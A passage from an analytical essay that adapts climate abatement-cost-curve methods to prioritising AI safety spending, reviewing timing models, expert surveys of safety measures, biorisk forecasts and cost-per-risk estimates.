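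The order reverses when the required cut exceeds 2.75 gigatonnes. In 25 years the cheap measure can reach 1.5 gigatonnes and the deep measure 1.25, for a total of 2.75, so any larger cut requires the deep measure to grow for longer than the cheap one.

Governments also set nearer targets, and Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte added one for 2020, a cut of 0.75 gigatonnes. An abatement cost curve drawn for 2020 would show the cheap measure as a bar 1.2 gigatonnes wide and the deep measure as a bar 1.0 wide, which is how far each could grow in 20 years. On that curve, the cheap measure alone more than covers the target. A planner who cares only about 2020 starts in 2010, uses the cheap measure with some of the deep one, and spends $28 billion. A planner who also has to meet the 2050 target uses only the deep measure, starting in 2006, and spends $112 billion for the same cut in 2020.

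The first planner can no longer reach the 2050 target, however much it spends. Deep can add at most 1.5 gigatonnes between 2020 and 2050 and must end at 2.25, so it must already supply 0.75 in 2020, which is the whole target for that year. Each tonne that cheap supplies instead in 2020 will be missing in 2050. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte calculate that a planner who turned to deep only in 2021 would reach 3 gigatonnes instead of 3.75. This result depends on the numbers they picked, and a milder 2050 target would leave room for some cheap abatement early on.

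The first planner would not see this problem on the 2020 curve. The bars for cheap and deep are nearly the same width, although deep has more than twice the potential, because a curve for a given date combines a measure's potential with how fast it can be implemented. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte want analysts to publish cost, full potential and speed as separate figures.

### Which results survive a carbon budget

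A government can instead limit total emissions over the whole period. Emissions under the plan for 2050 total 175 gigatonnes, against 255 in the baseline. When Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte set the limit at 175 gigatonnes and left the dates free, the cheap measure started first and the deep measure followed in 2023, four years before the cheap one reached its full potential. Total emissions are the same as under the plan for 2050, and the effect on the climate should be much the same, but the cost falls from $630 billion to $390 billion.

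Under an emissions budget, a tonne avoided in 2010 counts the same as one avoided in 2050, so early cheap abatement is worthwhile, but under a target for a fixed date, only the tonnes avoided in that year count, and earlier reductions are a by-product of scaling up to meet it. The case for starting the deep measure before the cheap one therefore depends on the fixed date. That order was not worthwhile under any of the budgets Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte tried.

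The two measures still overlap. With a budget tighter than about 195 gigatonnes, deep has to start before the planner has used up cheap, and at about 130 both start in 2000. Even with a loose budget of 210, the planner uses deep, although only 45 gigatonnes of abatement are needed and cheap alone could provide 56. Starting deep in 2040 lets cheap wait until 2011, and at a 5% discount rate that delay saves more than deep costs.

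Governments still prefer emissions targets for a set date, partly because under a budget each government is tempted to leave the cuts to its successors. But dated targets cause problems for a carbon price. Firms that look only at today's price won't start the deep measure in 2006 unless the price is $60 a tonne, and at that price they will also start the cheap measure, 20 years too soon. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte see this as a reason to set targets for particular industries, such as Europe's limits on emissions from new cars, though they warn that very narrow targets invite lobbying.

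In this simplified model, costs never fall as they did for solar panels, the measures don't affect each other, and the speed limit is absolute. Hallegatte described a softer limit in his interview with I4CE, saying that replacing every vehicle in 10 years would simply cost more than doing it in 30. The planner in the model also knows exactly when the deadline falls, unlike anyone planning for dangerous AI.

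### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

Several AI safety measures face bottlenecks that Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte list. Training auditors takes scarce skilled people. Standards depend on trusted institutions, and *We need unhobbled donors*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that organisations ideally need years to earn that trust from policymakers and AI companies. Basic research has to build up over time. Fitting a monitor to an existing model needs much less skilled labour, trust and accumulated research, so it is a quick measure, like tuning a petrol engine.

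The philosopher Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, set out how the value of work changes with its date. (An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe.) One consideration favours waiting. Ord calls it nearsightedness: the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of one kind of AI may find that developers built another kind, or that others would have done the work anyway. Four considerations favour an early start:

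- Course setting, or finding out which direction to take, is worth more before people have gone far in the wrong one.
- Self-improvement, such as training, pays off for longer.
- Growth, such as recruiting people who recruit others, compounds.
- Some research has serial depth, which means that each stage must wait for the one before, like the storeys of a skyscraper.

Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. He recommended a decade of work on growth or direction, followed by a shift to research on particular risks. He was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of at most a couple of years.

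These factors of ten are judgements that depend on when human-level AI is expected. Ord relied on a survey in which experts gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers. The decade he considered ended in 2024, so his reasoning implies that money should by now be moving from movement-building to direct work, even if the survey's dates were right.

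### Weighing an early danger against a later one

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put some of these considerations into a formula. He compared work that helps if human-level AI comes within 20 years ("soon") with work that helps if it comes 20 to 70 years out ("later"). Researchers have little idea how hard either problem is, so he assumed that each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of solving it. One more unit of work then adds a chance proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work the problem will receive before the deadline. This gives

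value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (p_soon ÷ p_later) × (n_soon ÷ n_later) × (r_later ÷ r_soon)

where p is the probability of facing the problem and n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, eight for the probabilities and five for each of the other factors.

| Factor | Median | Range |
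|---|---|---|
| Probability of soon, relative to later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work to soon, relative to later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work later will receive, relative to soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work done so far on later, relative to soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the problem of AI arriving soon was about three times as valuable as extra work on the problem of AI arriving later, even though his colleagues thought the later arrival more than four times as likely. The result depends on the factor of 10. If AI comes late, many more people will have had time to work on the problem, so today's contribution matters less.

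That calculation assumes that work today attracts no further work. Cotton-Barratt's second model instead assumes that effort on each problem grows exponentially from its current level. A 1% increase now is still a 1% increase at the deadline, so only the work done so far matters, and the ratio is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. This makes work on later AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. He thought the truth lay between the two models and tentatively concluded that people were paying too little attention to early AI.

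The spread of the estimates is a better guide to how reliable this result is. In the first model, using the lowest figure for every factor gives a ratio of 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt noted that using a different colleague's estimates might reverse the conclusion.

The Global Priorities Project, to which he also belonged, planned a larger model of the same kind. It would have estimated the marginal cost-effectiveness of AI safety work across scenarios that differ in when human-level AI arrives, how developers build it, and whether something better quickly replaces it. To estimate nearsightedness, the team planned to check how well people in the past had predicted what would help against a coming problem. The proposal's abstract, which the Future of Life Institute published, contains no estimates. It assumes that direct safety work is better if AI comes soon, and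 that theory and capacity-building are better if it comes later.

### How fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, asked how much of its money a single funder should spend each year. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The funder has a stock of money M, which earns interest at rate r, and spends x_R a year on research and x_I on influence over AI developers. With Cook's default guesses, research R and influence I change as follows:

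dM/dt = r × M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

dI/dt = x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 × c(t) − 0.25 × I

Research loses 3% of its value a year as it becomes outdated, and influence loses 25%. The term c(t) falls over time because more groups compete for developers' attention. Research and influence together make up preparedness. If AGI arrives in a given year, the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. The funder maximises the chance of success averaged over all possible arrival years, with later years discounted at 2%.

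The exponents make fast progress expensive. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling a year's research takes ten times the money. Doubling a year's gain in influence takes 32 times as much. Unlike Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte's planner, the funder can always go faster, but a rushed programme wastes most of what it spends.

The table shows the share of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets are the gain in the discounted chance of success over a funder who always spends 4%, half on research and half on influence.

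| Even chance of AGI by | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 25% (38%) | about 30% (39%) | about 35% (12%) |
| 2040 | about 18% (18%) | about 12% (15%) | about 8% (6%) |
| 2050 | about 15% (12%) | about 10% (12%) | about 5% (2%) |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year, which is below every figure in the table. Greater difficulty raises spending in the top row and lowers it in the others. If AGI is close, money saved for afterwards is useless, so a funder facing a hard problem spends heavily. If AGI is decades away, the same funder is on the flat part of the S-curve and does better to let the money grow until it can pay to reach the steep part. In the bottom right corner, timing hardly matters, since the best schedule beats the plain one by under 2%.

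Cook wrote that he gave each of the model's roughly 40 inputs at least five minutes' thought, and sometimes no more. He and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it barely accounts for safety research the funder doesn't pay for. About half of the fortune behind the estimate of the funder's capital belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt within weeks of publication. Money saved for a crisis can be lost before the crisis comes, but the main model includes only growth in savings.

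Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random. The best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few random draws and called the results preliminary. They still support spending more than 3% a year, but far less strongly than the 35% in the corner of the table suggests.

A second model from the same authors is closer to the choice between quick and slow measures. The funder has a stock of things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, and can convert it into things that fade, such as safety fixes for current systems. About 37% of the fixes' value remains after a year or so. If there is an even chance of AGI by 2040 or 2050, the funder should at first convert up to about 3% of the stock a year. If the even chance is by 2030, the funder should convert between 5% and 10%. Heavy conversion starts only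 after the most likely year of arrival. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* asked whether this was a reason to reject the model. The delay follows from the assumption that the stock grows by 40% a year at first, since waiting is better as long as the stock grows faster than the chance of an arrival shrinks.

Growth has also been disputed in 2026 for a different reason. The philosopher Will MacAskill has argued for saving money to spend later on AI systems that can replace human researchers. *Contra MacAskill on saving money*, a reply on the same forum, points out that many future donors already hold their wealth in AI companies. A donor with $1 billion might supply half of this year's philanthropic funding. If she waits for her investment to grow tenfold, the others' holdings will have grown tenfold too, and her $10 billion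 may be 1% of a trillion-dollar total. This is Cotton-Barratt's factor r again, and it favours giving early unless AI labour is productive enough to make up for a fiftyfold fall in her share.

### When nobody knows the date

Two forecasts from 2026 show how much depends on the deadline. Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published in March, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI to advance quickly, gives AI an even chance of matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030. Ord's own median is 2038, for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. The definitions differ, and both forecasts are wide. Kokotajlo gives a one in ten chance of a date after 2050, and Ord's 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years.

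Using either Kokotajlo's or Ord's forecast in Cotton-Barratt's formula changes the answer. Kokotajlo gives a 76% probability before January 2037 and 24% after, a ratio of 3.2, compared with the 2015 median of 0.22. Work on early AI then comes out ahead by 48 to 1 in one model and 9.5 to 1 in the other. Ord's forecast gives a ratio near 1, which puts work on early AI ahead by 15 to 1 and 3 to 1. The other factors in the formula date from 2015, and the growth of the field since then has probably lowered the factor of 10.

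A slow measure's priority can rise and then fall as the expected arrival of dangerous systems gets closer. If those systems will arrive in 2050, a research programme that takes 11 years can wait until 2039, and the difficulty of foreseeing which research will be useful is a reason to wait. If they will arrive in 2038, the programme has to start almost immediately, ahead of quicker and cheaper work. If they will arrive in 2030, it would finish too late to help.

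Because the date is unknown, the planner has to weight each measure by the chance that it finishes in time. The three measures below, including their delays and payoffs, are invented.

| Measure | Ready after | Incidents prevented per $1 million, if in time | Expected, Kokotajlo's forecast | Expected, Ord's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor on existing models | At once | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Training auditors | 3 years | 12 | 8.6 | 10.8 |
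| Basic research | 11 years | 30 | 7.2 | 15 |

On Kokotajlo's forecast, the chance of finishing in time is 72% for the auditors and 24% for the research. On Ord's, it is 90% and about 50%. The two forecasts rank the three measures in opposite orders, with the same costs and payoffs. A planner who weights the forecasts equally gets a third order, with research first at 11.1, the monitor next at 10 and the auditors last at 9.7. The table also overstates the monitor's value, because the monitor may stop working on the systems that developers build in 2038.

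A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord sees a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the project keeps 80% of its value. On Kokotajlo's forecast it would keep a little under half. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for the risk of finishing too late. He wants governments and academics to prepare more for transformative AI arriving early, but suspects that specialists in AI risk already concentrate on that possibility too much. He also thinks such preparation has the advantage that few people are doing it yet. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from the organisation Forethought, disputes the size of this advantage and treats the probability of each date separately from the value of work done for it.

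The schedule on which a slow measure delivers its benefit may matter as much as the forecast. The table assumes that basic research gives no benefit until its eleventh year, whereas Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte's deep measure cuts some emissions from its first year. If the research delivered a third of its benefit after three years, a third after seven and the rest after eleven, its expected value on Kokotajlo's forecast would rise from 7.2 incidents to 13.3, ahead of the monitor.

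## Expert surveys and forecasts of which AI safety measures work

Analysts can use meter readings to find out how much energy a heat pump saves. There are no comparable data for catastrophes that have never happened, so researchers have asked experts to judge which AI safety measures would work. Most of these surveys covered the measures' effects but not their cost.

### Ratings on a five-point scale

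Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked about 27 measures from the literature in a survey of 76 experts, about a quarter of the 303 they had approached. The experts worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They rated their agreement that each measure would reduce the risks in their field on a five-point scale. The three highest-rated measures were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, outside audits before a model's release, and pre-release risk assessments. More than 60% of the experts in each risk area agreed that these would work. But they also thought many of the other 24 were effective and technically feasible, so the ratings did little to distinguish between good measures.

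The experts also chose their preferred combination of measures, and each of the three leading measures appeared in more than 40% of the answers. Choosing a combination is closer to a real decision than rating measures separately, because an expert can leave out a measure that duplicates another. However, all three leading measures are ways of finding problems, and they might achieve little without a measure that compels developers to fix those problems. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully consider costs.

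For the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, did bring money into the question. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 did so. The respondents rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area:

- Importance: solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage.
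- Tractability: an extra $10 million over the next two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. They ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each question.

| Rank | Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
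| 1 | Forecasting the new abilities that appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for CBRN dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
| 44 | Access control for AI systems | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
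| 69 | AI feedback | 3.10 (10) | 2.80 (10) | 8.68 |
| 76 | Mathematical analysis of how training optimises a model | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Six of the top ten areas concern better tests for dangerous capabilities, and most of the lowest-ranked concern the theory of machine learning. That pattern is probably sound, but the order near the top is fragile. Three people rated the top area, and all gave it the highest mark for importance. If one more person had given it a 3, it would have dropped to joint fourth.

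The survey dropped 29 areas for lack of ratings, including auditing mechanisms and everything under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. Uuk and colleagues' panel rated outside audits among the best measures, but the later ranking omits them because too few respondents felt able to rate them. O'Brien and colleagues also deliberately left out governance, which Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) examined with 24 American experts in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*.

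Of the measures in these surveys, the promise score is the closest to the height of a bar on an abatement cost curve. Respondents judged what $10 million would achieve in each area, which is a sensible way to compare value for money, but the resulting ranking applies only to that budget. Access control is joint third in importance and 44th in promise, because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much. A government with $500 million might reasonably put it near the top. O'Brien and colleagues list such areas separately for funders who can spend more and wait longer.

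A rating also measures how strongly someone agrees, not how large they think the effect is. A respondent who is certain that a measure would cut the risk by 5% might choose "strongly agree", while one who sees a 50% chance that a measure would halve it might choose "agree". The second measure would then score lower despite having five times the expected effect. The ranking also depends a little on how the scale is numbered. If it had run from 0 to 4, the same answers would have put access control 48th.

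### Questions that assume the cost away

MxS's *The 2025 Peregrine Report* (2025) interviewed 48 experts from organizations such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the EU AI Office and several government AI safety institutes. It asked them which interventions would have a substantial effect within two years if money and talent were unlimited. This is a good way to collect ideas that people dismiss as too expensive, but it can't help a funder with a limited budget choose between them.

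*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., 2026), the largest survey of 2026, ranked risks rather than safety measures. It questioned 272 experts about 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which people answer, see how the group answered, and can revise. The experts judged each risk under business as usual and again under "pragmatic mitigations", a scenario that, according to MIT Sloan, assumed people had applied reasonable, cost-effective interventions. The difference between the two sets of judgments therefore estimates the combined effect of a large, unspecified bundle of interventions. It can't show that the bundle is cost-effective, because the scenario assumed that it was.

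A ranking of risks is hard to turn into a ranking of measures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* quotes a comment that the concentration of power is perhaps the most persistent risk, because the organisations that develop AI are often the ones best placed to profit from it, and technical interventions can hardly undo that. A risk like this may deserve great concern even if there is no good measure to fund.

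| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | How the question treated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues | 76 experts | 27 measures | Left it out of the ratings |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 researchers | 105 research areas | Fixed it at $10 million over two years |
| MxS | 48 experts | Interventions they named themselves | Assumed unlimited money |
| Saeri | 272 experts | 24 risks | Assumed that the measures were cost-effective |

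Asking about cost can change the ranking considerably. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, by Irregular, a company that sells AI security services, has one top-ten list by importance and another by cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective priorities are shared resources, protocols for assessing systems and practices for responding to incidents, all of which the field lacks. The most important ones tend to need governments, partnerships between companies and the state, or deep technical research, and many are also among the hardest to carry out. Irregular has an interest in how people see its priorities, but the two lists show how a survey that asks only about importance can send a small funder towards projects it can't afford.

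### A forecast of biological risk

The width of a bar on a marginal abatement cost curve can represent a probability, but not a rating such as 4.5. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises their answers for 2028.

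| Scenario | Median expert's estimate of the annual risk |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, developers would have to keep their most advanced models private and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. Major economies would also require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders.

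Subtracting the last row from the one above gives the width of a bar, 0.85 percentage points a year. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, the minimum in the question, that would be 850 expected deaths avoided each year. The subtraction is rough, because the median answers in the two rows may come from different people. It also applies only if AI has already given half of non-experts this ability. If there is a one in five chance of that by 2028, the expected width shrinks to 0.17 points, plus whatever the safeguards achieve in the other four-fifths of cases. The 0.4% refers to both parts together, so it gives one bar for the pair. The width of a separate bar for DNA screening would depend on which part was counted first, as with the filter and the monitor.

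The forecast does not give the height, which is the cost per death prevented. The forecasters did not estimate what it would cost developers to secure their models, what researchers and companies would lose without openly available models, or how much screening would add to the price of DNA. If the whole package cost $100 million a year, it would prevent deaths in the dangerous scenario for at most about $118,000 each. If it cost $10 billion a year, that limit would be about $12 million. Both costs are equally consistent with the forecast, but a health ministry would probably accept the first price quickly and argue about the second for years.

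The width of the bar is very uncertain. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 people about the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028, defined as one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more. If safeguards removed the same share of the risk in each case, a bar based on the 1% estimate would be 200 times as wide as one based on the 0.005% estimate, and the cost per death prevented would differ by the same factor.

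### Checking forecasters against a trial

Parry and colleagues could test part of this reasoning against a randomised trial that was under way. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks and the materials to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use language models from mid-2025, including some models with their biological safeguards removed. The forecasters predicted how many people in each group would finish all three core tasks.

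| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Subject specialists made the least accurate forecasts, although the groups were small and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions about who forecasts best. All of the groups expected the models to help, but the models of that period made no measurable difference.

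Forecasters have also underestimated AI. In the institute's earlier study, most participants thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so in April 2025. Because forecasters also overestimated how much a model would help a beginner at the bench, no single correction, such as halving every estimate, would have fixed both errors.

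Learning the trial's result changed estimates of the outbreak risk only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best varied widely in their first estimates of the outbreak risk, with the middle half between 0.01% and about 0.7%. The small change and the wide range are both reasonable, because a trial with beginners and harmless viruses tests one step on the way to an epidemic, and models have improved since. A forecaster can be right about that step and remain unsure about the later ones.

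### Comparing grants in pairs

Nuño Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, tried to quantify the value of safety work without asking for probabilities of disaster. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers compared the nine large AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field, had made in 2018. They estimated how many times as valuable one grant was as another, which avoids the need for a common unit such as lives or percentage points. The grants were by then four years old, and judging past work ought to be easier than predicting the results of new work.

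Comparisons of relative value can be checked for consistency without knowing the true value of anything. If a researcher says that a fellowship is five times as valuable as a workshop, and the workshop four times as valuable as a scholarship, then the fellowship should be worth 20 scholarships. If she later says that it is worth eight, at least one of her answers is wrong.

Sempere checked consistency by having the researchers value the grants by two methods and comparing the ranges that each considered 90% likely to contain the answer. His results for five researchers and five of the grants allow 25 comparisons. In nine of them the two ranges didn't overlap, so the researcher's two answers couldn't easily both be right. Two researchers accounted for eight of the nine conflicts, and two others had none. Consistent estimates aren't necessarily accurate, and a researcher could avoid every conflict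 by giving ranges too wide to help a funder much.

To save time, Sempere had given everyone a briefing that summarised the grants. Some participants complained that it contained his own opinions, and he later thought it might have pulled their estimates towards his, so even the agreement between researchers is hard to interpret. He considers the method useful for a quick first estimate or for finding out where people disagree. For important decisions, he recommends spelling out how each project is supposed to lead to a benefit. He took up the subject because such opinions already influence funding. *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) describes an earlier experiment with six researchers, who he estimated would together grant several million dollars.

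### What agreement is worth

Averaging many opinions cancels out the mistakes that people make separately and keeps the ones they share. Statisticians express this with a simple formula. If n experts are equally good and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ (rho), their average is as reliable as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

experts whose errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.3, a panel of 53 is worth about 3.2 independent experts, and a panel of 272 about 3.3. The 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody can measure how the errors of AI safety experts are related without outcomes to compare them with. But with any substantial correlation, enlarging the panel soon stops helping, for the same reason that a second monitor adds little if it misses the same cases as the first.

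AI safety experts are likely to share errors because they read the same papers and many depend on the same few funders. O'Brien and colleagues mostly invited people who were first authors on the publications they cited for each area, then asked respondents to rate areas that they knew. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable. Researchers are likely to think this of their own field anyway, so the result is weaker evidence than the strong signal to funders that O'Brien and colleagues take it to be. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can check how much respondents favoured their own work.

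A panel's ranking can also depend on which threats its members consider most serious. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 specialists, reports more opposition than expected to the field's standard views, such as the belief that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals. An expert who rejects that belief will value tests for deception less and may value rules on misuse more. Two panels could therefore rank the same measures differently even if they agreed on how each one works.

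The survey procedure can also produce consensus. When Parry and colleagues questioned people again, the middle range of their forecasts had narrowed considerably, but by then the respondents had seen both the trial's result and one another's forecasts. They may have learned from the result, or they may have moved towards other people's guesses out of politeness or self-doubt, and the survey couldn't separate the two. The same doubt applies to any Delphi study, in which participants see the group's answers but no outcome.

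Experts who rely on similar tools can agree with each other and still be wrong. Before the Michigan experiment on home insulation, a survey of auditors who all used similar software would have found strong agreement about the savings, but the experiment found that actual savings were much smaller than predicted.

The surveys are still good at exposing disagreement, which shared errors can't explain. Twelve of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents rated work on AI systems built to be verifiable and robust. Their ratings of its tractability varied more than if they had been spread evenly over the five options, so many must have chosen the ends of the scale. They can't all be right, and a small trial project might be worth more there than in areas where everyone already agrees. By contrast, the 16 people who rated research on detecting hidden capabilities were nearly unanimous that it was important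 and tractable.

Some of the judgements can also be tested without a catastrophe. The statement about tractability is a prediction that $10 million would bring measurable progress within two years. A funder could spend that sum on several areas, some ranked high and some low, and ask independent judges which had progressed most. The results would show whether the experts' judgements of tractability can be trusted, but not whether they are right about importance.

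### The case for leaving measures unranked

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, became known for comparing good causes by what they achieve with the money. Yet his 2023 essay *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* lists four ways to reduce the risk from misaligned AI without ranking them: alignment research, standards for AI development with monitoring to enforce them, a careful and commercially successful AI company, and better information security.

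Karnofsky calls the list a playbook rather than a plan because he thinks that the world has a reasonable chance of avoiding disaster from misaligned AI even without much more effort, and that many separate efforts can each improve the odds. A new company, by contrast, needs a plan because it won't exist unless several particular things happen. He prefers measures for which a little success helps a little and a lot of success helps a lot, even if people neglect the others. People can then try several at once and do more of what works. He has opinions about which measures most need extra attention, but advises most individuals to choose largely by what they are good at.

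That advice fits individuals better than funders. A skilled security engineer might protect a developer's models with very little effort but take years to become a mediocre alignment researcher. The height of each bar therefore depends on who does the work, and a single ranking for everyone would mislead her. A foundation can hire either person, but it has to divide a budget, and even an equal split assumes that the last dollar does as much good in each area. Karnofsky also prefers measures that help independently of one another, but some measures, including audits, don't.

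Unranked lists are easier for many parties to accept, because governments that disagree about which problem comes first can still agree that a given problem belongs on the list. Scientists from several countries met in Singapore in April 2025 and agreed on a set of research priorities, which O'Brien and colleagues count among the unranked overviews. A second meeting in May 2026 led to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which is meant to persuade governments and companies to invest enough in safety research for it to keep pace with AI's capabilities.

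The value of ranking research areas depends on the budget. O'Brien and colleagues identify 15 areas as the most promising. A funder with $150 million could give each of them the $10 million assumed in the survey without needing to rank them. A funder with $30 million would have to pick three, and the third and fourth areas on the list are half a point apart on a 25-point scale. One of those two scores is based on the opinions of four people and the other on the opinions of nine.

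## Calculated estimates of AI safety per dollar

Surveys record what experts believe a safety measure would achieve. A few people have instead tried to calculate it with a formula, choosing the inputs and dividing the result by the measure's cost, much as Meier did for refrigeration insulation. Nobody appears to have published a marginal abatement cost curve for AI safety measures.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post by a non-profit that studies AI safety, describes a developer that adopts whichever safety measures reduce risk most per unit of cost, which amounts to moving from left to right along a marginal abatement cost curve. The post applies this to a developer that cares about the risk but is in a hurry, and to some developers that don't share the concern but will make concessions up to a fixed cost. *Safety tax functions* plots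 a different curve, showing how much safety spending an AI project would need as its spending on capabilities grows. A project whose curve stays below the chart's 10% line is safe if it spends a tenth as much on safety as on capabilities. The curve is illustrative and has no bars for separate measures.

### What a percentage point of risk is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asked what share of its income the United States should devote to the problem. Jones started with the value that American agencies put on a life when they assess safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If that risk is spread over the next twenty years, this comes to $5,000 per person a year, nearly 6% of GDP.

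That figure is a ceiling, because it is what people should pay to remove the whole risk for certain. To turn it into a budget, Jones needed to know how much risk the money would remove. His formula, slightly rewritten, is

remaining risk = (1 − φ) × δ + φ × δ × (1 − ξ)^x

Here δ (delta) is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ (phi) is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and x is total spending, measured in years of GDP. ξ (xi) is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones's central values are 1% for δ and 0.5 for both φ and ξ. With these values, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and no amount of spending lowers it below 0.5%.

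With these inputs, the model's best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones changed the inputs one at a time and got results from 5.9%, if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if people also care about one future generation the size of today's population. He then ran 10 million simulations with the inputs drawn at random, and the average result was 8.1%. The best plan was to spend at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and nothing in a third, usually because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. He told Stanford GSB (2026), his business school's magazine, that even a 1% probability justifies economically large action.

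The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the $10 million a life that Jones started from. Spending at that rate for ten years comes to about $134,000 a person. In his table, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. Even removing all of the removable risk would be worth only $50,000 a person.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model values a remaining life at 180 years of consumption but treats income over the whole ten-year period as a single unit, so it counts ten years of spending as one. When costs and benefits are both measured in years, the central inputs don't justify any spending, because even the first dollar, which does the most good, removes risk worth only about 40 cents.

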